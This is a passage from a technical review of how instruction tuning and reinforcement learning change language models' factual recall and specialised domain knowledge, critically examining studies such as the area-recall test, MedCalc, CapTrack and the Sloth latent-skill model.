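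To choose a model, Khalil and Mourad first ran a quick test on 100 places whose areas they knew. They asked for each area in several wordings and sampled 8 to 12 answers. Base models received unfinished sentences, such as "The area of X is". Tuned models received both those sentences and questions through the chat interface. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure.

The first three columns of results show how often a model's most common answer was right, using its best wording. The last two show how often at least one sampled answer was right.

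| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Any sample right: base | Any sample right: tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The chat interface can't explain the gap for Gemma 3 27B, because the tuned model did no better when given the same kind of sentence as the base model. Size can't explain it either, since Gemma 2 27B is equally large and lost only 8 points. With 100 questions, a 30-point gap is too large to be due to chance, though an 8-point gap may well be.

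For the contest, Khalil and Mourad used the Gemma 3 27B base model. Each prompt listed a few completed examples, such as the area of Lake Victoria, and ended with an unfinished line about the subject in question. The system sampled 64 to 256 continuations and kept the answers that recurred. It scored 0.684, compared with 0.568 for their best system using the tuned version through its chat interface.

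This comparison changes more than the weights. The chat system generated candidate answers using a variety of hints, checked each one with a yes-or-no question, and used a fitted statistical model to choose among them. Khalil and Mourad also ran the base model's system with tuned weights, which is a cleaner comparison because only the weights change. Switching to the tuned weights lowered the score by 0.085 for both Gemma 3 models, by 0.016 for Mistral Nemo and not at all for Gemma 2 27B. For Gemma 3 27B, the weights therefore account for about three quarters of the 0.116 difference between the two contest scores.

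The contest also gives full marks for a blank entry when a question has no answer, such as the city where a living person died. Khalil and Mourad added a separate check on whether each person was alive, which raised the score on that relation by 0.030. But the area questions all have answers, and the base system still led on them by 0.820 to 0.617. Its lead was only 0.012 on which countries share a border, where the facts are much better known.

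### Did Gemma 3 forget the areas?

Khalil and Mourad concluded from the 100-question test that "the tuned model forgot facts it learned". Gemma 3's tuned versions did give fewer correct answers, but the facts could still be stored in their weights.

Khalil and Mourad chose each model's best wording using the same 100 questions they used to score it, which inflates the scores, especially for models whose results vary a lot between wordings. This is unlikely to have produced a gap of 30 points. The contest, which used separate questions, also showed a substantial loss for Gemma 3.

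The narrow choice of facts is a bigger limitation. Khalil and Mourad used the quick test only on areas and stadium capacities, because a program can easily check numbers. The 5% rule is also strict. Lake Constance covers 536 square kilometres, so a model that rounds this to 500 gets no credit. If tuned models round more often, they will score worse without having forgotten anything. Checking how far off the wrong answers were would show whether this happened.

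The main evidence for forgetting is that the correct answer often didn't appear in any of the tuned model's samples. Khalil and Mourad say they tested both models with matching completion prompts, but in their table the tuned model's figure comes from chat. Eight to 12 samples are also too few to show that the model has lost an answer. If the chance of producing the correct answer falls from 10% to 2%, the chance of seeing it at least once in 12 samples falls from 72% to 22%. Even at 2%, it would appear at least once in 256 samples more than 99% of the time. Tuned models often give less varied answers, which makes this kind of miss more likely.

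However, less variety can't be the whole explanation, because tuning must also have changed the most common answer for many of the places. When Gemma 3 27B was given sentences to complete, its most common answer was right 88% of the time before tuning and 58% afterwards. If tuning had only made the model give its most common answer more often, this accuracy would have stayed the same.

The model could still rank the right area second or tenth, or it could have lost it altogether. Taking hundreds of samples per question or giving the model time to reason would help distinguish these possibilities. Brief further training could also help. In Harmon and colleagues' Qwen2.5 comparisons, a little reasoning training restored lost knowledge scores.

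### Training on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman and colleagues studied one way that instruction tuning could make stored facts harder to retrieve. They asked a base version of Google's PaLM 2 each question many times, using ten different sets of worked examples, and labelled a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then trained copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

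The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the models had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. It then fell as they learned the rest. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

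Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has learned to answer, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers test accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at its best point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

The worst case was training on unknown facts alone. Accuracy on facts that the base model had consistently got right fell from 95.6% at its best point to 55.8% by the end of training. The training questions didn't cover these facts, so the model hadn't learned wrong answers to them directly.

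Fifty passes is far more than an ordinary developer would use, and stopping early avoided nearly all the harm. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the test with more realistic data, tuning a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Before training, the model answered 82.0% of familiar factual questions correctly. Across the training runs, accuracy peaked at 86.9%, but ordinary instruction tuning left it at 79.5%. A developer could therefore report that tuning improves recall or reduces it, depending on whether they stopped near the peak or trained longer.

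The two groups explain the decline differently. Gekhman and colleagues thought that a model trained on facts it doesn't know learns to answer without relying on what it does know. Kaplan and colleagues found that invented facts about realistic-sounding names caused a lot of forgetting, while even a million facts about random codes caused almost none. This suggests similar names interfere with each other, since a general habit of guessing should cause forgetting in both cases.

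### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning can also raise recall if the reward depends on it. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models to answer short factual questions without reasoning first. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct, giving a reward of 1 or 0. The researchers removed test questions that asked for facts in the training set, so memorising the training answers wouldn't raise the score. Their results, in percent before and after training, were:

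| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA (difficult factual questions) | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The scores that Yang and colleagues label "Base" come from the released Instruct models, which had already been post-trained. The table therefore shows that further training can improve an assistant's recall, but not whether the further-trained model beats the original base model. Some of the gain could be recall that earlier post-training had suppressed.

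Some of the measured gain may also come from clearer phrasing rather than better recall. Human reviewers checked 100 answers from before the training and 100 from after it. The judge accepted 45 of the earlier answers and 59 of the later ones, a rise of 14, while the reviewers accepted 56 and 64, a rise of 8. The judge had wrongly rejected more of the earlier answers, perhaps because the later ones were clearer. The samples are too small to correct the measured gain precisely.

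Most of the remaining gain seems to come from making stored facts easier to reach. For Natural Questions items that a model initially got wrong, the researchers counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 samples. Training corrected the model's main answer in about 52% of cases where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and in 6–13% of cases where it had never appeared. With 256 attempts per question, the gap between the starting and trained models narrowed a lot, which means that the starting models could already produce many of the answers occasionally.

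SimpleQA scores didn't improve, probably because the starting models almost never answered its questions correctly, which left few correct answers to reward. A strict reward rule can cause the same problem. When Yang and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, Llama's score on Natural Questions rose by 2 points instead of 16, because exact matching rejected correct answers that were worded differently.

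In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that already had reasoning training, on TriviaQA questions and let it reason before answering. An exact match earned the full reward, and a longer answer that contained the correct one earned half.

On TriviaQA, exact matches rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. But when another model first extracted the answer from each reply, the score rose only from 60.1% to 70.0%. About 17 of the 27 points gained in exact matches therefore came from stating the answer in the expected form. The extracted score also rose on Natural Questions, from 30.7% to 34.9%. A 0.6-point rise on SimpleQA could have been chance.

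Ma and Hewitt found that in many of the questions the model got right only after training, the correct answer came up sooner, though the model used slightly more reasoning on average. They didn't find that its reasoning had become obviously better. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model brought up Rabindranath Tagore before answering with an invented Pakistani author, while the trained model immediately answered Rudyard Kipling.

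When Ma and Hewitt instead used supervised training on the correct answers to the same trivia questions, with almost no reasoning, recall fell to about 26%. The original model scored 45.2% with its reasoning turned off, so the loss of reasoning can't account for the whole drop. Training on the model's own correct answers, along with the reasoning that led to them, raised the score to 63.8%.

### Finding a medical code

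Some facts are easier to recall because they belong to a system. In the medical coding system ICD-9-CM, code 57.95 means replacement of an indwelling urinary catheter. A model that can't produce that meaning directly may reach it by recalling the relevant chapter, then the codes beginning with 57, then the specific procedure.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested this with MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test of medical codes. They asked for the answer alone, for an answer with an explanation, or for the model to work through the hierarchy before answering. The scores are percentages, taking each model's most common answer over three runs:

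| Model | Answer alone | With explanation | Through the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, base | 22.1 | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, ordinary assistant | 37.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning model | 48.2 | 51.3 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary assistant | 54.1 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning model | 77.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 |

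Telling DeepSeek-V3 to use the hierarchy reduced its gap with DeepSeek-R1 from 23.7 points to 7.5. The prompt didn't reveal the codes' meanings, so V3 must already have had much of the relevant information. R1 barely benefited from the same instruction, probably because it was already doing something similar.

The Qwen results conflict with Khalil and Mourad's, since the tuned assistant beat its base model with every prompt. But the base model's 22.1% is below chance, which suggests that it had trouble with the format. The gap between the two models also shrank from 15.8 points to 6.5 when both had to go through the hierarchy. These are public models with different training histories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

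Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment using PopQA. They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large text collection, then tested it on different types of fact, using common facts that it had failed to recall in three attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the test score from 0% to 10.1%, while supervised training on the same data raised it to only 0.96%.

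The starting score was 0% because the researchers selected questions the model had missed, so some of the improvement could come from luck on another attempt. The much smaller rise after supervised training suggests that luck was a minor factor. Repeatedly sampling new answers from the model and training it on the correct ones raised the score to 9.6%, almost as high as with reinforcement learning. A single round reached only 2.4%, so repetition seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. However, Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning clearly beat a similar procedure.

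Reasoning can also hinder recall when a fact requires little searching. Zhang and colleagues asked models to find the closest category that two patent codes share. DeepSeek-V3 reconstructed the path better than R1 when the codes were two steps apart, but R1 did better from four steps onwards. The test had only 20 questions at each distance, so the exact crossover point is uncertain.

### Why recall falls in some experiments and rises in others

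Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies started with different models. Khalil and Mourad compared base models with finished assistants, while Yang et al. and Ma and Hewitt trained finished assistants further. Gemma 3 could lose recall when Google turns it into an assistant and regain some if someone later rewards it for answering factual questions.

The effect of that later training depends largely on what is rewarded. The 32B Olmo 3's PopQA score fell during reinforcement learning that didn't target recall, whereas PopQA scores rose in all three models when Yang and colleagues rewarded correct facts. Recall may therefore fall in ordinary post-training because the objective doesn't include it, even if it doesn't inherently conflict with the other skills.

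How common a fact is also matters. Training that makes a model prefer a wrong figure about an obscure lake may leave widely repeated facts intact, such as which countries border France. Reinforcement learning can recover facts that the model occasionally produces, but on SimpleQA it has far fewer correct answers to reinforce. A recall benchmark of well-known facts could therefore miss a loss that would matter to a hospital looking up rare drug codes.

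Whether a model recalls a stored fact can depend on the prompt, as DeepSeek-V3's large gain from going through the hierarchy shows. Something in the particular training run must also matter, because Gemma 3 did much worse than its base model even on matching sentences, while Gemma 2 27B, with the same number of parameters, lost little or nothing.

Post-training does not reliably improve factual recall and sometimes reduces it. The clearest gains come from training that specifically rewards recall. Researchers could test whether such training raises recall above its pretrained level or only restores what earlier post-training lost. They could train the tuned version of Gemma 3 with a factual reward, then compare the result with the original base and tuned versions. All three models would get the same questions, with worked examples and several hundred attempts per question.

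## Depth in specialised domains

Knowing a field's terms, solving its problems and helping its practitioners are different abilities, and most experiments on domain depth test only one of them. For example, if a nurse asks an assistant whether an antibiotic dose is too high for a patient with weak kidneys, a good reply depends on knowing what creatinine clearance is, calculating it from the patient's details, and giving the nurse something usable, which might mean asking for a missing blood test result.

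A model can have domain depth, instruction following or recall without having the other two. Meditron 7B had extra pretraining on medical text but no instruction tuning, and *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found it unusable for structured clinical questions.

### Predicting a missing technical term

Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, built a test of whether a model knows a field's terms. Their program turns a collection of specialist text into questions without help from experts or another language model. They ran it on research papers in four fields: artificial intelligence, the physics of social systems, population biology and economics. It works in four steps:

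1. **Find the topics.** The program collects recurring phrases from the papers' abstracts, drops generic ones and merges near-duplicates. This leaves about 300 topics per field, such as "disease spread" or "monetary policy".
2. **Match sentences to topics.** It converts each sentence and topic into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then keeps the sentences that are close enough to a topic.
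3. **Choose the technical words.** For each topic, it looks for words that are frequent in the matching sentences but don't appear under most other topics. A second version of the test favours rarer terms.
4. **Cut the sentences.** It ends each sentence just before a technical word, and the model has to predict that word. Each topic gets 50 of these prompts in each version.

One biology prompt ends with "infectious disease spread in highly coupled", and the missing word is "metapopulation", meaning a group of separate populations linked by migration.

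The model doesn't have to write the word. It gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the score is the correct token's place in that list:

$$\text{rank}(w\mid c)=1+\big|\{v : p(v\mid c)>p(w\mid c)\}\big|$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $w$ is the correct token, and the bars denote the number of tokens $v$ that have a higher predicted probability than $w$. The best possible rank is 1. If a term has several tokens, the program ranks each one given the correct earlier tokens, then averages the ranks, so a two-token term with ranks of 12 and 2 scores 7.

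A few very poor predictions could dominate a field's average rank, so Sharma and colleagues discard the lowest and highest 20% of ranks before averaging. For ranks of 1, 2, 5, 40 and 9,000, this lowers the average from about 1,810 to about 16.

They use ranks instead of probabilities because post-training often makes a model more confident. If tuning raises the top word's probability from 40% to 90% and shrinks all the others in proportion, every rank stays the same.

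Sharma and colleagues compared six base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with their chat versions. The base models generally ranked the missing terms better. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B got worse in all four fields after tuning, while Qwen2 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B changed less and occasionally improved. The paper plots these differences without listing them, so it's hard to say how large a typical loss was. Some losses may also matter little in practice, since a term that slips from 20th place to 30th was already unlikely to appear in the model's answer.

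### Does completing text favour base models?

Prompting with half a sentence from a research paper may favour the base model, because developers train chat models to answer requests. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that pretraining taught both versions to complete text and that the results follow a consistent pattern.

The uneven losses are some evidence that the format alone didn't cause them. If it did, every chat model should show losses, yet Llama 3.1 8B was almost unaffected. But developers use different amounts and kinds of chat training, so the disadvantage from the format could also vary between models.

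Sharma and colleagues took 281 prompts from a deep learning textbook and found that six base models' scores on them correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with their scores on the automatic test. They also showed that Llama 2 7B predicted AI terms better after extra training on AI-related papers than after extra training on materials science. These checks are good evidence that the test detects differences in knowledge between models that all complete text in the same way, but they don't show that a gap between a base model and a chat model comes from a difference in knowledge.

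One way to find out is to rank ordinary words in the same sentences, such as "increase" or "however". If tuning worsens those predictions just as much, the chat model has become worse at continuing research papers in general, and its technical knowledge may be fine.

Memorisation is another possible explanation. The sentences came from RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text, so the base models had probably been trained on many of them. Tuning could weaken a model's memory of exact wording without affecting its understanding of the field. The method makes it easy to avoid this problem by building the test from papers newer than the models.

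An unfamiliar format can also hurt base models. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave models practice on a test before scoring them. They first used reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, which taught the models the format. They then trained them on the other questions without using their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often.

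Before this practice, fine-tuned versions of a 7B maths model beat the base model by 27 points on average. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, although models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead. On a test of diagnosing patients from their history, examination, lab results and scans, practice raised base models' scores substantially, to around the accuracy of doctors. Some of this improvement could be real learning, since rewarding the most common answer also makes a model more consistent. But a base model's low score on an unfamiliar clinical test is weak evidence that it lacks clinical knowledge.

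### Clinical calculations in models of up to a trillion parameters

Few studies give the largest base models and their tuned versions the same medical or legal test. Munjal and colleagues did so with MedCalc, a test of 55 kinds of clinical calculation, from converting a drug dose to scoring a patient's risk of a disease. They tested eight pairs of models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A question counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct (pass@20).

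Without a worked example in the prompt, tuning lowered Llama 3 70B's score from 51.7% to 44.9% and Kimi K2's from 76.2% to 70.1%, but raised DeepSeek V3.1's by 2.8 points and Qwen3 8B's by 4.8. With one worked example, tuning lowered the scores of all four models.

The apparent loss of domain depth in some very capable models is based on an uneven comparison, because the base and tuned versions of each model generated their attempts differently. For a base model, the researchers continued from each of the 20 most likely first tokens, which produces 20 different openings. For a tuned model, they sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and 0.05 allows almost no randomness. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, sampling at this temperature picks the more likely one about 99.97% of the time. The tuned models' 20 attempts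 were therefore probably near-copies, so they had little more than one real attempt per question.

Extra attempts help most when the answer is easy to guess. Risk, severity and diagnosis calculators mostly add up points from a checklist, so the answer is usually a small whole number. One common stroke-risk score runs from 0 to 9, and 20 random guesses would include the right answer 88% of the time. A drug dose or a lab value is much harder to guess.

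If varied guessing explains the base models' lead, that lead should be largest on the checklist questions. Regrouping the published scores shows that it usually is. The table gives the change from base to tuned model in percentage points. "Formula" combines the lab, physical, date and dosage categories, and "checklist" combines risk, severity and diagnosis. Judging by the increments between scores, there are about 667 formula questions and 380 checklist questions.

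| Model | No example: all | Formula | Checklist | One example: all | Formula | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +4.8 | +16.3 | −15.5 | −4.6 | +3.0 | −17.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | −9.9 | −6.9 | −15.3 | −2.9 | +1.5 | −10.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | −6.8 | −2.1 | −15.0 | −19.1 | −8.8 | −37.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +2.8 | +3.2 | +2.5 | −4.2 | +0.3 | −12.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −6.1 | −0.3 | −16.3 | −14.6 | −5.5 | −30.5 |

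Kimi K2's loss without an example comes almost entirely from checklist questions. With an example, three of the five models did slightly better on formula questions after tuning. The scores of the smallest base model, Qwen3 0.6B, also suggest guessing. Without an example, it solved 93% of the diagnosis questions but only 10% of the dosage questions, and such a small model is unlikely to be that good at diagnosis.

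Some real loss may remain. Llama 3 70B and Kimi K2 lost 8.8 and 5.5 points on formula questions when given an example. Without an example, Kimi K2 solved 22 of the 40 dosage questions and its base model solved 32, a gap that would matter in a hospital. But varied attempts also help on formula questions, though less. Scoring only the first attempt, or sampling both versions identically, would give a much clearer answer. Munjal and colleagues leave identical sampling to future work.

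### Likely copying errors and disagreeing graders

Some of the MedCalc figures also look wrong. Without an example, the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence because different companies made them. Comparing these base models with their tuned versions gives two of the largest apparent losses from tuning, 22.6 and 33.1 points, so at least one of those losses is unreliable.

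A second match between scores casts doubt on the 4.8-point gain for Qwen3 8B. The base Qwen3 8B's scores without an example are the same as the base Qwen3 0.6B's scores with one example, in all seven categories and overall. If these figures belong to the smaller model, the gain isn't real.

Munjal and colleagues also tested the models without asking them to reason step by step. The tuned models did worse, and the paper concludes that they depend more on the prompt. But all eight base models' scores match those from the step-by-step test to two decimal places. Both sets of scores may have come from the same run, so they can't show how base models respond to the change in prompt.

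The choice of grading program matters as well, as Munjal and colleagues found on Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems. This table shows the change from base to tuned model under two graders:

| Model | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi K2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

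Both columns cover the same models and problems, but Qwen3 14B loses 10.8 points in one and 0.8 in the other. In one case the researchers checked by hand, Math-Verify did not recognise two ways of typesetting ¼ as equal. In another, both programs rejected "C" because the reference answer was "(C)". MedCalc answers need less typesetting, so this problem should matter less there. But the researchers told tuned models to answer in a structured format and used a small language model to extract base models' answers from free text, which could create other errors.

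### Training an assistant further on law or medicine

Training a finished assistant in a specialised domain raises the opposite concern, that it may lose general abilities. *CapTrack* measured this in seven already tuned models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on legal or medical data using instruction tuning, DPO, or one followed by the other. Half of the 60,000 instruction examples and 40% of the 126,000 preference pairs were specialist, and the rest were general.

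The study reports changes relative to the starting model, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as a 10% loss. After instruction tuning on legal data, the Llama models lost 13.5% on instruction following, 16.6% on tracking a conversation over several turns, and up to 29.4% on tests in other languages. Gemma lost 11.3% on a combined measure of knowledge and skills, mostly in maths and programming, while Qwen was stable on that measure. Larger models didn't consistently lose less. The legal version of the 80B Qwen model improved slightly on a general knowledge exam and on instruction following but lost 16.4% on multilingual tests, which a developer who checked only the usual benchmarks would have missed.

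DPO did much less harm than instruction tuning. With the amount of data, share of specialist material, learning rate and batch size matched, instruction tuning caused an average loss of 12.66% and DPO 2.71%. The frozen copy that DPO trains against probably limits how far the model drifts. Running DPO after instruction tuning also reversed some of the loss. For example, Llama's loss on instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. In a smaller test on three mid-sized models, reinforcement learning with a legal reward model caused an average loss of around 4%.

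These averages also include changes that aren't losses of ability. CapTrack counts shorter replies and fewer bullet points, tables and emojis as forgetting, and these produced some of the largest changes. Instruction tuning on legal data cut the measure of reply length by 39.3% for Gemma and 35.8% for Llama, but many lawyers might prefer shorter replies. Another measure removes the question from the end of a long prompt and penalises a model that declines to answer, although declining seems reasonable when there is no question. Gemma's score on this measure fell by 54.9%.

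The losses also don't seem specific to specialised training, because training on general instructions didn't cause consistently smaller losses. They aren't inevitable either. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), eight models received further clinical pretraining followed by model averaging, and each matched or beat its starting model's average score on general tests in German.

### What the specialist training improved

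*CapTrack* also checked whether the models got better at law and medicine. Each cell gives the median of the seven models, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The first three rows show percentage changes from the starting model. The last row shows how often, as a percentage, another language model preferred the trained model's medical advice to the starting model's, so 50 means no difference.

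| Test | Instruction tuning | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning (LegalBench) | +1.2 (−0.7 to +9.6) | +3.2 (0.0 to +15.4) | +1.4 (−0.8 to +18.9) |
| Classifying health advice | +3.6 (−33.8 to +140.3) | +3.1 (+0.7 to +11.9) | +6.1 (−7.6 to +139.1) |
| Identifying causal claims in medical papers | +34.2 (+14.6 to +349.8) | +4.0 (−44.7 to +175.0) | +26.3 (−49.2 to +341.5) |
| Medical advice preferred (AskDocs) | 30.4 (8.9 to 42.2) | 79.2 (68.8 to 88.5) | 84.5 (59.2 to 86.5) |

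The gains in law were small for most models. The gains in medicine were huge, but they are less impressive than they look. Gemma 3 4B's score on the test of causal claims rose by 349.8%, so it can't have started above about 22%. Random guessing among the test's four labels would get about 25%, so the model most likely learned how to use the labels. The instruction data also included examples of both medical tasks, classifying health advice and causal claims.

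In the last row, instruction tuning made every model better at the medical exercise of identifying causal claims, but the judge preferred the patient advice each model gave before tuning. The instruction data included flashcards and classification tasks, which may have taught the models to give short answers that make poor medical advice. The DPO data came partly from the same kind of online medical questions that AskDocs uses. Each method did well on what its data covered. The judge is a language model, so its preference is an imperfect guide to whether advice is safe.

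### Exam scores and professional usefulness

Other medical models show the same separation. *Tug of Watts* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised Qwen3 14B's average on a set of medical exams from 74.7% to 81.0%, but a higher exam score doesn't guarantee better clinical reasoning. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several medically tuned models did worse on MR-Bench, a test meant to reflect real clinical reasoning, than the models they were tuned from, despite strong gains on exam-style questions. The paper suggests that training data drawn largely from exams or synthetic cases doesn't capture the complexity of real patient records.

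Training can also improve a model's open-ended medical answers much more than its exam scores. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model that the South Korean company NAVER trained partly on simulated consultations. On the hard part of HealthBench, which grades open-ended health answers against detailed checklists, its score rose from 23.0 to 41.9, or from 23.8 to 51.5 when the model could reason first. On a version for professionals, it rose from 37.9 to 50.2 without reasoning. Scores on four multiple-choice medical tests stayed level or rose slightly, so judging the model by those tests alone would understate its improvement.

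Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, similarly found that across base models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, scores on multiple-choice knowledge exams were only weakly correlated with how well the models' tuned versions did on HealthBench. A better predictor was whether the base model favoured a good answer over a flawed one. A language model wrote an answer that met every item on a checklist, then a version of similar length that broke some of them. They report correlations above 0.9 between base models' results on this test and the tuned models' scores across medicine, law and finance, instruction following and creative writing.

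This suggests that much of the ability to give good professional answers is already present before post-training. It doesn't show whether post-training increases or reduces that ability, because the base models chose between answers while the tuned models wrote their own. The correlation could also arise partly because larger models tend to do better at both.

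## Separating post-training from pretraining data and model size

Comparing one company's assistant with another's mixes the effect of post-training with every difference that existed beforehand. These invented scores for two base models and their chat versions show how misleading that can be:

| Model | Law | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 60 | 30 |
| Chat A | 57 | 75 |
| Base B | 68 | 35 |
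| Chat B | 66 | 70 |

Before any post-training, base A was already 8 points behind base B in law. Base B might be a larger model, or its pretraining text might include more court judgments. Someone who tested only the chat models would find A 9 points worse at law and 5 points better at following instructions, and could attribute the whole law gap to a trade-off in company A's post-training.

The gap between two chat models always splits into two parts:

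$$S^{\text{chat}}_A-S^{\text{chat}}_B=\big(S^{\text{base}}_A-S^{\text{base}}_B\big)+\big(\Delta_A-\Delta_B\big)$$

Here $S$ is a score and $\Delta$ is the change from a base model to its own chat version. For law this gives −9 = −8 − 1, so only 1 point of the 9-point gap arose during post-training. For instruction following it gives 5 = −5 + 10. Company A's post-training added 10 points more than company B's, but its base model started 5 points lower, so its chat model leads by only 5.

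Post-training did lower both law scores, by 3 points for A and 2 for B, but these losses are much smaller than 9 points. With only two pairs of models, we can't tell whether A lost the extra point because of company A's recipe or because base A would lose more than base B under any recipe.

### Fitting latent skills to leaderboard scores

Public leaderboards list scores for hundreds of models, but these models differ in size, data and post-training all at once. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) fits a statistical model that separates some of these influences. Its main purpose is to predict a large model's scores from those of a smaller model in the same family, such as Llama 3, but it also estimates the effect of tuning.

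They assume that scores on many benchmarks depend on a few latent skills. If models that do well on one maths test nearly always do well on another, for example, a single skill can account for both results. Skill $k$ of a model in family $i$ is:

$$\theta_{ik}(s,t)=\alpha_{ik}+\beta_{k1}\log s+\beta_{k2}\log t+\beta_{k3}\log s\,\log t$$

Here $s$ is the number of parameters and $t$ is the number of training tokens. The three $\beta$ values, which are the same for every family, set how much size and data raise the skill. The last term lets the effect of extra data depend on model size. The intercept $\alpha_{ik}$ is the family's own advantage or handicap in that skill.

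A second formula turns skills into a predicted score on benchmark $j$:

$$\mu_{ij}=\gamma_j+(1-\gamma_j)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_k\lambda_{jk}\,\theta_{ik}+b_j\Big)$$

$\gamma_j$ is the score from random guessing, $\lambda_{jk}$ is how much the benchmark depends on skill $k$, and $b_j$ is how easy the benchmark is. As in the DPO loss, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. On a four-option exam, guessing scores 25%. If the sum in brackets is 0, the predicted score is 62.5%. If tuning lowers the sum by 0.2, the prediction falls to 58.8%.

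Maia Polo and colleagues used scores on 12 benchmarks from 30 families, or 53 when base and tuned versions count as separate families. A base model and its tuned version have the same size and essentially the same number of training tokens, so the $\beta$ terms cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\theta^{\text{tuned}}_{k}-\theta^{\text{base}}_{k}=\alpha^{\text{tuned}}_{k}-\alpha^{\text{base}}_{k}$$

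This is the same subtraction as in the invented example, but in units of skill. It draws on several benchmarks and often several model sizes, so one odd test result matters less.

The difference between the intercepts isn't a pure measure of post-training, because an intercept includes everything about a model family except model size and number of tokens. Subtracting the base model's intercept removes the effect of the pretraining data that both versions share, but it leaves any effect of the prompt format and any benefit from tuning on questions like those in the test.

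The method also assumes that tuning shifts a skill by the same amount at every model size. In Google's FLAN experiments, tuning hurt small models and helped large ones. Using one intercept per family would average these opposite effects, perhaps to nearly zero.

### What Sloth found about reasoning

Maia Polo and colleagues settled on three skills and named each after the benchmarks that depended on it most. Tuning greatly raised "instruction following" in every family they plotted, and they found no strong evidence that it changed "knowledge". In the main text, they report no clear rule for "reasoning", which tuning raised in some families and lowered in others, but in a figure caption they describe the effect as "moderate and negative". Both descriptions could be true if most families lost a little and a few gained.

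The labels "knowledge" and "reasoning" can mislead. "Knowledge" depends mainly on grade-school science, sentence completion and working out what a pronoun refers to. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, which include questions on law and medicine, count mostly towards "reasoning", along with several maths tests. A model family that got worse at law and better at maths could therefore show no change in "reasoning".

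The results also depend partly on how many skills the analysis includes. With two, instruction following is mixed in with other skills, and the benefit of tuning no longer shows. With four, the instruction-following skill no longer has a clear meaning. The finding on reasoning held up better when the number of skills changed.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to 285 models in 170 families. It ties each of four skills to one benchmark: competition maths, instruction following (IFEval), common-sense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and difficult logic and language puzzles (BBH). It also treats the family intercepts as random draws from a bell curve, which gives a range of plausible values for each family instead of a single estimate.

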